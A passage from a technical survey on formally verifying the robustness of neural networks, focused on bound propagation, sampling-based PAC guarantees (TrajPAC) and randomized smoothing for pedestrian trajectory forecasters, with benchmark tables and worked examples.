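| CIFAR10, 32 steps | 18 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen movements, 30 steps | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Pen movements, 45 steps | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Refinement recovered a smaller share of samples at longer sequence lengths. For the pen-movement networks, eight at each length, it recovered 119 of 400 samples (30%) at 30 steps and 57 of 400 (14%) at 45 steps. For LSTMs, it recovered 112 of 176 (64%) at 2 steps and 42 of 200 (21%) at 7 steps. Five splits remove a smaller share of the total slack when there are more steps, and each LSTM step adds several gate approximations.

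A sample counts as recovered if refinement certifies it at the first radius where the unrefined bounds failed, so it may have gained as little as 0.001 in certified radius. These rates therefore differ from the usual verified rates, which give the share of samples certified at one fixed radius.

Refinement took longer than the unrefined method in every configuration. The running time grew with sequence length, because each split requires new bounds for all later steps. Tanh networks took longer than ReLU networks, since the program has to recompute their enclosing lines in every case. Ranking the units with SHAP also took longer for longer sequences, but the program does this only once per sample. Checking the cases took most of the time.

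The only baseline was the same POPQORN-style method without splitting. This isolates the effect of refinement but does not show whether refinement beats Cert-RNN, DeepPrism or the general tools that also split activations. The results also depend on one set of 50 samples per data set and on SHAP rankings that use random samples. Lin and Hong recommend repeating the tests with several trained networks.

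### From class labels to future positions

The networks in these tests are all classifiers, and none forecasts trajectories. Ko and colleagues restricted POPQORN to classification because it is not obvious what counts as a mistake in other tasks. Du and colleagues left open whether Cert-RNN gives useful bounds for networks that turn one sequence into another, and Lin and Hong listed encoder-decoder networks as future work.

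The pen-movement classifiers are the closest to trajectory forecasters because their input is a path, but they output a digit, which changes which inputs matter. Ko and colleagues found that later pen movements could generally change more than earlier ones without affecting the label. In the pedestrian example, by contrast, the latest position matters most, with a weight of 4 in the third forecast compared with −3 for the position before it.

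Back-substitution can bound any output of the network, not only class scores, so it can bound each future coordinate. The displacement error is then at most the distance from the true position to the farthest point of the bounded range. Suppose the pedestrian in the original example, with 0.1 m of movement in each input, actually walks to 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m. The linear bounds limit the errors to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 m, so the ADE is at most 0.5 m. Interval arithmetic gives limits of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.7 m, or an ADE of at most 0.9 m. With a limit of $s=0.6$ m on the ADE, only the linear bounds prove label robustness.

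Loose bounds are a bigger problem in forecasting than in classification. A classifier's certificate only needs to show that one score stays above the others, so loose bounds can be enough when the network is confident. In a forecast, every centimetre of slack in the bounds adds to the error that the certificate has to allow, and a limit of several metres would be of little use for planning a path around a pedestrian. The forecaster in the example is also unusually easy to bound, because the bounds on all its activations are exact at a radius of 0.1 m. A trained LSTM decoder has three gate products per hidden unit at each of its twelve steps, and none of their bounds is exact.

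## What current verifiers can handle

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues wrote that traditional verifiers "are unable to deal with the size of modern neural networks". They added that the most popular forecasters are very large and give random outputs, which makes it hard to apply constraint solvers or abstract interpretation (the family of methods that includes bound propagation). They developed a sampling method instead.

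A limited literature search found no sound verification of a trajectory, motion or vessel forecaster, so the evidence here comes from other networks that share features with forecasters. It suggests that neither size nor randomness alone rules out verification. Attention and decoders that take their own outputs as input are more serious obstacles, because bounds loosen quickly in them.

### Network size

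*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports how seven tools performed on 25 benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN won this edition too, and the table gives its results on six benchmarks.

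| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Collins RUL | Convolutional, sensor time series | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| cGAN | Image generator with random inputs | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 | Convolutional, images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
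| CIFAR100 | Convolutional with skip connections, images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ViT | Transformer, images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on over a third of the problems for vision transformers (ViTs) about 2,000 times smaller. However, the benchmarks are not equally hard, since some VGGNet16 problems change only one pixel, while the ViT benchmark leaves out problems that basic linear bound propagation solves easily. Even a large ReLU network can be easy to verify when few inputs change, or when they change very little, because few activations then need approximating.

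Collins RUL is the closest of these benchmarks to forecasting. Its networks take a window of sensor measurements from an aircraft component and estimate how much longer the component will last. In the robustness problems, between 2 and 16 inputs can change by 5% to 40%. For comparison, a pedestrian's track of eight positions has 16 coordinates. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems. But these networks contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU, and none of the 25 benchmarks includes a recurrent network, a graph network or a trajectory forecaster.

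An unsupported operation can stop a verifier even when the network is small. The designers of one benchmark started with a database system in which one network's output selects the next network to run. Because this switch was inconvenient or impossible to verify, they trained a single larger network to replace the system. MemoNet, one of the four forecasters Zhang and colleagues tested, retrieves past trajectories from a memory. If a small change to the input can alter which trajectories it retrieves, a verifier has to cover each possible selection.

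### Attention

An attention layer computes a weighted average of several vectors, such as one for each neighbour or each past position. It derives the weights from the data. With a query vector $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, and leaving out a scaling factor, the output is

$$\sum_j w_j v_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i)} .$$

Transformers consist largely of attention layers, which use softmax to turn the scores $q\cdot k_j$ into weights. When the observed positions change, the queries, keys and values all change, so a verifier has to bound the query-key products, the softmax, and the products of weights and values. It can enclose each product between two planes, as for LSTM gates. Softmax is harder to bound because every weight depends on every score.

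Earlier bounds treated the weights separately and ignored that they add up to 1. Suppose a layer averages two positions, 2 m and 3 m, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that each lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Separate bounds put the average between $0.3\times2+0.3\times3=1.5$ m and $0.7\times2+0.7\times3=3.5$ m, which extends beyond both positions. With $w_2=1-w_1$, the average is $3-w_1$ and lies between 2.3 and 2.7 m, a range one fifth as wide.

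In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) built the constraint that the weights sum to 1 into linear bound propagation for networks that read words in photographs. Their method replaces the weight that has the widest range with 1 minus the sum of the others, which is linear, so back-substitution can continue through it. They never saw this replacement reduce the share of words they could certify.

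The networks in the ViT benchmark are much simpler than most transformers in use. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation, which would give the verifier another quotient to bound, whereas batch normalisation is a fixed linear function once training ends. With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 62.5% of the problems, PyRAT 41.5% and NeuralSAT 33.5%. The benchmark's designers had removed every problem for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, so most of the unsolved properties are probably true, but the tools could not prove them in time.

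### Decoders that feed on their own outputs

One of the word readers that Shao and colleagues certified resembles an encoder-decoder forecaster. Its encoder turns the photograph into a sequence of feature vectors, and its LSTM decoder outputs one character at a time. At each step, the decoder receives an attention-weighted average of the features, its own previous hidden state and the character it just predicted. Shao and colleagues compared it with a reader with one LSTM layer and no such feedback, and with a five-layer transformer that predicts all characters in parallel. The networks had 500,000 to 700,000 parameters, and all were trained against PGD attacks, which makes networks easier to certify.

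The experiment covered the first 200 words that the network read correctly in each of six data sets. A word counts as certified if the verifier proves that no perturbation within a given L-infinity radius can change the network's output text. The table gives the certified share at three radii, in pixel values, averaged over the data sets.

| Reader | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
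| One LSTM layer, no feedback | 97% | 73% | 40% | 49 |
| LSTM decoder with feedback | 91% | 60% | 29% | 92 |
| Transformer, all characters in parallel | 97% | 71% | 55% | 14 |

The certified share for both LSTM readers dropped sharply for words longer than nine characters, and the method struggled with the feedback decoder at 11 or more characters. For comparison, a pedestrian forecast usually has 12 steps. The transformer lost less on long words because a longer output does not make the network deeper. A forecaster that outputs all future positions at once should have the same advantage. Shao and colleagues doubt that current methods can certify the larger text readers used in practice, which stack several bidirectional LSTM layers.

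Feeding a network's outputs back in as inputs is likely to make verification harder for a forecaster than for a network that reads text. Once a verifier has proved that a character cannot change, it can treat that character as a constant at the next step. But a forecast position almost always has a range of possible values, and the verifier has to carry the whole range into the next step.

Software agents that act in an environment have a similar loop, because each action affects what the agent observes next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies such agents in two ways. One is bound propagation through time, which computes lower and upper limits for every state variable at one step and starts the next step from those limits. It is fast, but it loses the relationships among variables between steps. In the pedestrian example with an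 input change of 0.1 m, it bounds the third forecast position between 0.8 and 3.7 m, even with linear bounds inside each step. This is no tighter than the range from interval arithmetic, and the exact range is 1.3 to 2.7 m.

Their other method writes all steps as one mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, an on/off variable records whether its input is positive. This encoding is exact for networks with ReLU, so it would return 1.3 to 2.7 m in the example. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of on/off variables. A decoder with 128 ReLU units and 12 steps needs 1,536 on/off variables. Hosseini and colleagues use the fast bounds to fix some of them in advance, and report verification up to ten times faster than earlier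 work. LSTM gates use curved functions, which the method would have to approximate, so it would no longer be exact.

### Graph layers and star sets

Many forecasters treat the people in a scene as the nodes of a graph, with edges between those who may influence each other. A simple graph layer updates the feature vector $h_i$ of each person from those of the neighbours:

$$h_i'=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,W h_j\Big),$$

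where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between persons $i$ and $j$. If the edge weights are fixed, everything except ReLU is linear, and a verifier needs no new kind of bound.

The latest version of the open-source verifier NNV, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe in *NNV3*, supports several types of graph layer. It represents the possible values in a network as a star set,

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha\le q\,\Big\},$$

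where $c$ is a centre, the $v_i$ are directions in which the values can vary, and the inequalities limit the coefficients $\alpha_i$. A zonotope is the special case in which each coefficient lies between −1 and 1 and there are no other constraints. The extra constraints are useful when a verifier splits a ReLU into cases, because they record which inputs belong to each case.

In the pedestrian example with an input change of 0.3 m, the inputs are $x_0=0.5+0.3\alpha_1$ and $x_{-1}=0.3\alpha_2$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ lie between −1 and 1. If the pedestrian stepped forward, the third forecast is $2.0+1.2\alpha_1-0.9\alpha_2$. Its minimum over this whole range is −0.1 m, the same loose bound that a closed formula gives after splitting. A star set adds the condition for a forward step, $\alpha_2-\alpha_1\le\tfrac53$, which excludes the point where that minimum occurs and raises the bound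 to the exact value of 0.2 m.

Finding the minimum over a star set requires solving a linear program instead of evaluating a formula, and the number of cases can double with every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. To avoid this doubling, NNV also has an approximate mode that encloses both cases in one star set. On 20 ACAS Xu problems, the exact mode proved 8 properties and reached the limit of 900 seconds per problem on 9. The approximate mode proved 10 properties and took an average of 0.7 seconds per problem.

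Tumlin and colleagues tested graph layers on networks that estimate voltages in a 24-node power grid. They used ten graphs for each of three network types and changed the power values by between 0.00001 and 0.01. They describe this as a demonstration of feasibility, not a study of how the method scales. A busy street scene may have a similar number of nodes, but its edges are less stable than power lines, because a forecaster may link two people only if they are within, say, 3 m of each other. If every coordinate can change by 0.1 m, the distance between two people can change by up to 0.28 m. A neighbour measured at 2.9 m may or may not be linked, so the verifier has to cover both graphs. With $k$ such neighbours, it has to cover up to $2^k$ graphs.

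NNV3 can also verify networks that take time series of varying length, which would suit the short histories of newly detected pedestrians. It does not yet support attention, decoders that take their own outputs as input, or networks that combine graphs with time. It can therefore handle several components of modern forecasters, but not most complete forecasters.

### Random outputs

A forecaster with random outputs usually draws a noise vector $z$, called a latent variable, and computes the forecast $f(X,z)$ from the track $X$ and the noise. A verifier can treat $z$ as an additional input with a bounded range. The cGAN benchmark does this for networks that generate a camera image of a vehicle from a requested distance and four latent values. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Three tools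 solved all 21 problems, so random outputs do not by themselves prevent verification.

However, the benchmark restricts the latent values to small ranges. A forecaster normally draws them from a Gaussian distribution, which is unbounded, so verification needs a cut-off. With 32 latent values and a cut-off of three standard deviations, about 92% of draws fall inside the range. A range this wide may include every mode the forecaster can produce. In that case, the output bounds have to contain both the crossing and waiting paths, and are probably too wide to prove label robustness.

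Pure robustness offers a way around this problem, because a verifier can compare the forecasts that the perturbed and the clean track give with the same noise. It is enough to prove

$$\mathrm{ADE}\big(f(X,z),\,f(\hat X,z)\big)\le s$$

for every allowed track $X$ and every $z$ in the chosen range. The verifier can do this by joining two copies of the network that share $z$. Another option is to draw 20 noise vectors in advance and reuse them for every forecast. The forecaster then becomes 20 networks without randomness, which a verifier can check one by one.

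Diffusion models are harder to verify. MID, another forecaster in Zhang and colleagues' tests, starts from a random path and gradually removes the noise by running the same network many times. Each pass uses the previous pass's output, so a verifier has to cover the whole sequence, including any noise the model adds along the way. None of the 25 benchmarks contains a diffusion model, and NNV3's list of supported networks does not include them. Zhang and colleagues' doubts about sound verification still hold for these forecasters.

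### Restricting the perturbation set

A smaller perturbation set can make verification easier without any change to the network. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, apply this idea to video. A sticker on a road sign appears in many consecutive frames, so they require the change to be the same in each frame. If $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the weights that a unit in the first layer gives to one pixel in $T$ frames, and each pixel value can change by at most $r$, the unit's input can change by at most

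$$r\sum_{t=1}^{T}|w_t|\ \text{ for independent changes},\qquad r\,\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\Big|\ \text{ for a shared change}.$$

When the same change applies to several inputs, weights of opposite sign offset each other. Spatio-temporal bound propagation accounts for this by computing exact bounds for the first layer, then uses faster, looser bounds for the remaining layers.

This could help forecasters considerably, because many tracking errors affect a whole track. If a vehicle misjudges its own position, every position it reports by radio may be off by the same amount. In the pedestrian example, the third forecast is $4x_0-3x_{-1}$. Changing the two positions independently by 0.1 m can move it by 0.7 m, but shifting both together by 0.1 m moves it by only 0.1 m. For a recurrent network, a verifier could use the linear bound that POPQORN computes, which has a coefficient matrix $A^{(t)}$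 for each input step. If the change is shared, the verifier would add these matrices before taking the norm, so that opposite effects at different steps cancel.

Varghese and colleagues compared their method with CROWN-IBP, which combines linear bounds with interval arithmetic. The share of clips classified correctly with a certificate rose from 2% to 19% at a radius of 0.001 for a network that recognises activities in video. For a network that chooses among three steering directions, it rose from 0% to 84% at a radius of 0.01, matching the network's accuracy on clean video. These certificates cover only changes that lie within a patch and follow the sharing rule, not independent noise in each frame. They also report a speed-up of more than a thousandfold over an earlier star-set method for video, but the variant in that comparison samples points and does not give sound bounds.

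### Sampling when sound analysis is intractable

For networks that are too large or complex for sound analysis, NNV3 has a sampling-based mode. It trains a simpler model to approximate the network on the perturbation set, then measures the approximation error on a separate random sample of inputs. It widens the simpler model's output range by a high quantile of these errors and checks the property on the widened range. Because the method only needs to run the network, it works for any architecture, including those that use attention, feedback or diffusion.

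Tumlin and colleagues tested it on three properties of TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images, and confirmed each in about two minutes. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution give an output inside the computed range. This took 9,230 samples per property, a number that fits a threshold at the second-largest error. If more than 0.1% of inputs had larger errors than the threshold, at most one of the $m$ samples could have come from that group. The probability of this is at most

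$$0.999^m+m\times0.001\times0.999^{m-1},$$

which first falls below 0.001 at $m=9{,}230$.

This is a PAC guarantee, so the range may miss the outputs of some inputs, and a reported proof can be wrong. On the CIFAR100 benchmark in the 2025 competition, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed counterexamples a rounding tolerance of one millionth, 19 of NNV's 190 results counted as wrong. NNV's entry that year included a sampling-based mode for larger networks, which probably explains both the high number of proofs and the errors.

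## TrajPAC: verifying a forecaster through a sampled linear model

NNV3 is a general verifier, but Zhang and colleagues had already developed a method similar to its sampling mode specifically for forecasters in 2023. Their method, TrajPAC, adapts DeepPAC, an earlier method for classifiers. TrajPAC leaves the forecaster unchanged and needs only its outputs, not its weights. It runs the forecaster on thousands of randomly perturbed tracks, fits a linear model to the resulting errors, and checks the robustness property on that model. As with NNV3's sampling mode, a positive answer is a PAC guarantee, not a certificate.

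### Fitting a model of the forecast error

The program draws $K$ inputs uniformly at random from the L-infinity box of radius $r$ around the observed tracks of the pedestrian and any neighbours. For each input $X_i$, it runs the forecaster and measures an error $d_i$. For label robustness, this is the distance from the forecast to the true future. For pure robustness, it is the distance to a forecast for the unperturbed track. The program then fits an affine function, a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus a constant, by solving

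$$\min_{\alpha,\beta,\lambda}\ \lambda\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |\alpha\cdot X_i+\beta-d_i|\le\lambda,\quad i=1,\dots,K .$$

The margin $\lambda$ is the largest gap between the model and any sampled error. However complicated the forecaster is, this remains a linear program, because the $X_i$ and $d_i$ are fixed numbers by the time the fitting starts. Zhang and colleagues chose an affine model because a continuous function is nearly affine on a small enough region, and because its maximum over a box has a simple formula. The largest value of model plus margin is

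$$U=\alpha\cdot\hat X+\beta+r\lVert\alpha\rVert_1+\lambda .$$

If $U$ is below the limit $s$, TrajPAC returns "yes". If $U$ is above $s$, it looks for a counterexample among the samples and runs the forecaster at the corner of the box where the model is largest. If any of these inputs gives an error above $s$, it returns "no" with that input. Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

The pedestrian example from the earlier sections is a best case for the method. Suppose the pedestrian speeds up and walks to 1.4, 2.1 and 2.8 m, while the forecast is 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m. If each input can move by 0.1 m, the forecast falls short on every allowed track, so the ADE is exactly $2.1-3x_0+2x_{-1}$. Three samples that do not lie on one line are enough to recover this formula with a margin of zero. The bound is then the true worst case, 1.1 m, which occurs at a corner of the box ($x_0=0.4$, $x_{-1}=0.1$) that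 does not have to be sampled.

Random outputs widen the margin. If the same forecaster also shifted its whole path by a random amount of up to 5 cm in either direction, the error at any input would vary over a 10 cm range. No function of the input can predict this shift, so with many samples the margin approaches 5 cm. The same margin applies everywhere in the box, so one extreme random shift among thousands of samples can raise the bound at the far corner.

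### How many samples the guarantee needs

The guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, a theory of optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints. The ideal model would satisfy the constraint above for every input in the box and every random output. TrajPAC imposes it only on the samples, and the theory limits how often the solution can fail elsewhere. For an error rate $\epsilon$ and $T_p$ observed positions, Zhang and colleagues require

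$$K\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\eta+2T_p(N+1)+1\Big).$$

With confidence at least $1-\eta$, a new random draw then falls outside the margin with probability at most $\epsilon$. The draw includes the perturbed tracks and the forecaster's randomness.

The bound grows with the number of coefficients because a more flexible model can fit the samples closely without fitting the rest of the box. With $\epsilon=\eta=0.01$ and $T_p=8$, the bound is about 4,300 samples for a lone pedestrian and about 36,300 with ten neighbours. In the underlying theorem, the bound depends on the number of variables in the program, including $\lambda$, which the formula omits. Including it would add a negligible 200 samples.

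For crowded scenes, TrajPAC reduces the number of samples needed by fitting in two phases. The first phase fits all coefficients, by ordinary linear regression if necessary, and identifies the largest ones. The second phase draws new samples and solves the linear program for only those coefficients, keeping the others fixed. This preserves the guarantee because the new samples were not used to choose the coefficients. Fixing coefficients may widen the margin, however, and cannot shrink it. In the experiments, the second phase used 12,000 samples for three of the four forecasters, which allows 54 free coefficients. For MID, the diffusion model, it used only 3,000, which allows 9, fewer than the 16 coordinates in a single pedestrian's track.

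### What a "yes" leaves open

At $\epsilon=0.01$, up to 1% of random draws may break the margin, and an attacker can search for those draws. When the result is "yes", Zhang and colleagues do not check for a counterexample, because one would not contradict the guarantee.

Random sampling is poor at finding the inputs an attacker wants. Suppose the error is largest when all 16 coordinates of a lone pedestrian's track shift in particular directions. A uniform draw gets all 16 signs right with probability $2^{-16}$, or 1 in 65,536, so the chance that at least one of 12,000 samples does is about one in six. With ten neighbours there are 176 coordinates, and the chance is practically zero. The linear model partly makes up for this by extrapolating to the corner of the input region where the error is largest, but the theorem does not guarantee that the extrapolation is accurate at any particular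 point.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their guarantee is far stronger than ordinary statistical PAC guarantees because the fitted model serves as a witness that the property holds, but it is no stronger as a statement about the share of bad inputs. Drawing 459 samples and finding no violation is enough to show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of draws exceed the limit $s$, because $0.99^{459}<0.01$. This number does not depend on the number of neighbours. A "yes" from TrajPAC also implies that none of the second-phase samples exceeded $s$. With 12,000 such samples, the same calculation limits the share of violations to about 0.04%, far below the nominal 1%.

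The linear model is more useful as a guide to where the forecaster may fail. In one test of MemoNet at a radius of 0.1 m, an adversarial track produced an error of 1.19 m, which exceeded the largest sampled error of 1.14 m but stayed within TrajPAC's bound of 1.49 m.

The coefficients also show which inputs matter most. Zhang and colleagues found that recent positions tend to have larger coefficients than older ones, and that the pedestrian's own track often matters more than those of neighbours. On one trajectory, MemoNet was most sensitive to neighbours walking towards the pedestrian, and Trajectron++ to neighbours walking away.

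### Results on pedestrian forecasters

Zhang and colleagues tested Trajectron++, MemoNet, AgentFormer and MID on 15 trajectories, three chosen at random from each of the five ETH and UCY scenes. They used a radius of 0.03 m and limits of 1 m for label robustness and 0.5 m for pure robustness. The table shows how many times each answer occurred.

| Forecaster | Label: yes | Label: no | Label: unknown | Pure: yes | Pure: no | Pure: unknown |
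|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 8 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| MemoNet | 11 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentFormer | 1 | 13 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| MID | 5 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 27 | 8 | 41 | 5 | 14 |

The forecasters' results on the label test do not follow their accuracy on clean tracks. MemoNet and AgentFormer had nearly the same average best-of-20 ADE over the 15 trajectories, at 0.40 m and 0.39 m, yet MemoNet passed the label test on 11 trajectories and AgentFormer on one. MID was the most accurate, at 0.30 m, but failed the test on eight. The ranking is rough because it is based on only 15 trajectories.

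All these tests use best-of-20 error, so a "yes" for label robustness applies only to the closest of 20 forecasts. For pure robustness, the sampling scheme draws one forecast for the clean track and measures its distance from the nearest of 20 forecasts for the perturbed track. This can detect when the perturbation removes a mode, which the original definition misses. The clean forecast may belong to the lost mode, in which case none of the 20 will be near it.

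A "no" can result from chance rather than from the perturbation. The counterexample consists of a perturbed track and a particular set of 20 random forecasts, all of which may happen to miss the true path. This may explain why MID passed the pure test on six trajectories for which TrajPAC found a counterexample to label robustness. Running the forecaster the same number of times on the unperturbed track would show how many of these failures occur without perturbation.

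#### Gradient attacks as a check

To check the "yes" answers, Zhang and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer with PGD. PGD found no counterexample in the 23 "yes" cases for these two forecasters, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that TrajPAC is empirically sound. However, PGD succeeded in only 6 of the 21 cases where TrajPAC had already found a counterexample, so its failure to find one in the "yes" cases is weak evidence that none exist. They did not attack MemoNet or MID, which account for 43 of the 66 "yes" answers.

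PGD did better on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which has overhead recordings with positions in pixels. The radius there was 2 pixels and the limit was 50. On three trajectories, TrajPAC returned "no" for Trajectron++ in all six label and pure tests, and PGD succeeded in all six. Neither MemoNet nor MID passed every test.

#### Tightness and larger radii

For label robustness, TrajPAC's upper bound exceeded the largest sampled error by an average of 0.20 m (MemoNet) to 0.38 m (AgentFormer). For pure robustness, the average gap was 0.06 to 0.16 m. With a limit of 1 m, a gap of 0.38 m leads to many "unknown" answers unless TrajPAC also finds a counterexample.

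Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis at larger radii for one trajectory from the Zara1 scene. All errors are in metres.

| Forecaster, radius | Label: bound | Label: largest sampled | Answer | Pure: bound | Pure: largest sampled | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoNet, 0.03 m | 0.98 | 0.81 | yes | 0.35 | 0.23 | yes |
| MemoNet, 0.05 m | 1.12 | 0.87 | unknown | 0.47 | 0.32 | yes |
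| MemoNet, 0.10 m | 1.49 | 1.14 | no | 0.72 | 0.49 | unknown |
| Trajectron++, 0.03 m | 1.01 | 0.86 | unknown | 0.45 | 0.37 | yes |
| Trajectron++, 0.05 m | 1.07 | 0.86 | unknown | 0.48 | 0.38 | yes |
| Trajectron++, 0.10 m | 1.12 | 0.91 | unknown | 0.57 | 0.43 | unknown |

For MemoNet, both the errors and the gap grow with the radius. For Trajectron++, the largest sampled label error hardly changes when the radius more than triples, which suggests that most of this error comes from the model's inaccuracy and random outputs rather than the perturbation. At 0.03 m, Trajectron++ missed a "yes" by about a centimetre.

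### Sampling time

The forecaster accounts for nearly all the running time. Zhang and colleagues used a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. The last column of the table is the number of samples in both phases divided by the sampling rate.

| Forecaster | Samples | Samples per second | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 42,000 | 51.5–52.3 | 13–14 minutes |
| AgentFormer | 42,000 | 12.4–16.3 | 43–57 minutes |
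| MemoNet | 32,000 | 0.94–1.92 | 5–9 hours |
| MID | 7,000 | 0.13–0.14 | 14–15 hours |

Fitting the linear model then takes about a second. Zhang and colleagues say that model learning and verification take seconds, but they leave out the sampling. Even for Trajectron++, the whole analysis is far too slow to run in a moving car, so TrajPAC is a tool for testing forecasters on recorded cases. The simple count of 459 samples would take about 9 seconds for Trajectron++ and an hour for MID.

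### Objections to TrajPAC

Bahari and colleagues, who use randomized smoothing instead, raise three objections to TrajPAC.

They point out that the linear model depends on the noise used to fit it. This is a serious problem because the 1% refers to uniform draws from the box, and real errors have a different distribution. The sensing noise that Salehi and colleagues assume has a standard deviation of 1 cm per coordinate for a pedestrian 10 m away. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, about 96% of noisy tracks lie inside the 3 cm box, and about 64% have no coordinate off by more than 2.2 cm. The tracks in this second group make up only 0.7% of the box's volume, so a forecaster could fail on all of them and still satisfy the guarantee, though this is unlikely in practice.

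The theorem holds for any sampling distribution, so a tester who knows the distribution of the sensor noise can sample from it instead. The guarantee then covers random noise of that kind but not attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

Bahari and colleagues criticise TrajPAC for often needing more than 30,000 samples, compared with 100 in their own experiments. The figure is accurate for three of the four forecasters, but the comparison favours smoothing because their published algorithm computes output bounds directly from the sampled forecasts, without correcting for sampling error. TrajRS, a smoothing method that does correct for it, uses 10,000 samples per input in its main experiments, and Zhang and colleagues describe its efficiency only as competitive with TrajPAC's.

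TrajPAC needs its samples once for each recorded case, whereas smoothing adds runs of the forecaster to every forecast on the road.

The third objection is that TrajPAC is probabilistic and so does not guarantee robustness. Smoothing with a finite number of samples is probabilistic too, but only the PAC guarantee leaves out a fraction of the inputs, up to $\epsilon$, even when the sampling went well. More samples can lower $\epsilon$, but never to zero. The objection is therefore decisive if the concern is an attacker, but much weaker if the concern is random noise with a known distribution.

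Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also wrote TrajPAC, add in the TrajRS paper that TrajPAC can at best give a lower bound on the robust radius, whereas TrajRS gives a theoretically exact radius for its smoothed forecaster. Even the lower bound is not guaranteed, since a counterexample may exist inside a radius for which TrajPAC returned "yes". But TrajPAC's answer applies to a car that runs Trajectron++ without smoothing, unlike the exact radius from TrajRS.

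## Median and mean smoothing of pedestrian forecasters

Randomized smoothing's guarantee covers every track in the perturbation set, including the rare ones that TrajPAC can miss. It follows from a property of Gaussian noise, so it is available for base forecasters of any size or architecture. Bahari and colleagues were the first to apply the method to trajectory forecasters. They released their work in March 2024 and presented a revised version, with a new denoiser and a new treatment of modes, at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2025.

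### How much a shift can change a probability

Suppose a program adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of a track $x$. Let $A$ be any set of tracks, such as those for which the base forecaster predicts that the pedestrian will step into the road, and let $p$ be the probability that the noisy track lies in $A$. Now suppose a sensor error or an attacker shifts the track by $\delta$, with L2 length $R$, before the program adds the noise. At any point $z$, the probability density with the shift, divided by the density without it, is

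$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of the shift. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the set with probability $p$ that gains most from the shift therefore consists of all points beyond some plane perpendicular to $\delta$. Any other set leaves out some of these points, and replacing its lower-ratio points with them would increase the gain.

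For this worst-case set, only the noise along $\delta$ matters. Let $\Phi(v)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $v$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. If $p$ is below one half, the plane lies $-\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations away from $x$, and the shift moves the track $R/\sigma$ standard deviations towards it. The same formula holds for larger $p$. For every set $A$ and every shift of length at most $R$,

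$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac R\sigma\Big)\;\le\;\mathbb P(x+\delta+\varepsilon\in A)\;\le\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac R\sigma\Big).$$

Applying the upper limit to the tracks outside $A$ gives the lower limit. With $R=0.1$ m and $\sigma=0.2$ m, a shift can raise a probability of 50% to at most 69%, and a probability of 1% to at most 3.4%.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if a base image classifier gives noisy copies of an image the same label with probability $p_A>\tfrac12$, the majority label cannot change within a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is larger than the radii from earlier proofs. They also showed that no larger radius can be guaranteed without further knowledge of the classifier, because a classifier that divides its inputs along the worst-case plane reaches the limit exactly.

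### Bounds on the median

Forecast coordinates are numbers rather than labels, but the theorem still applies to statements about them, such as "the coordinate is at most 2.5 m". *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this to certify the corners of object detectors' bounding boxes. Its smoothed predictor returns the median output over noisy inputs.

Write $q_p(x)$ for the $p$-quantile of one output coordinate under noise, the value that the coordinate stays below with probability $p$. Take the quantile at $p=\Phi(R/\sigma)$. After a shift of length at most $R$, the probability of staying below the same value is at least

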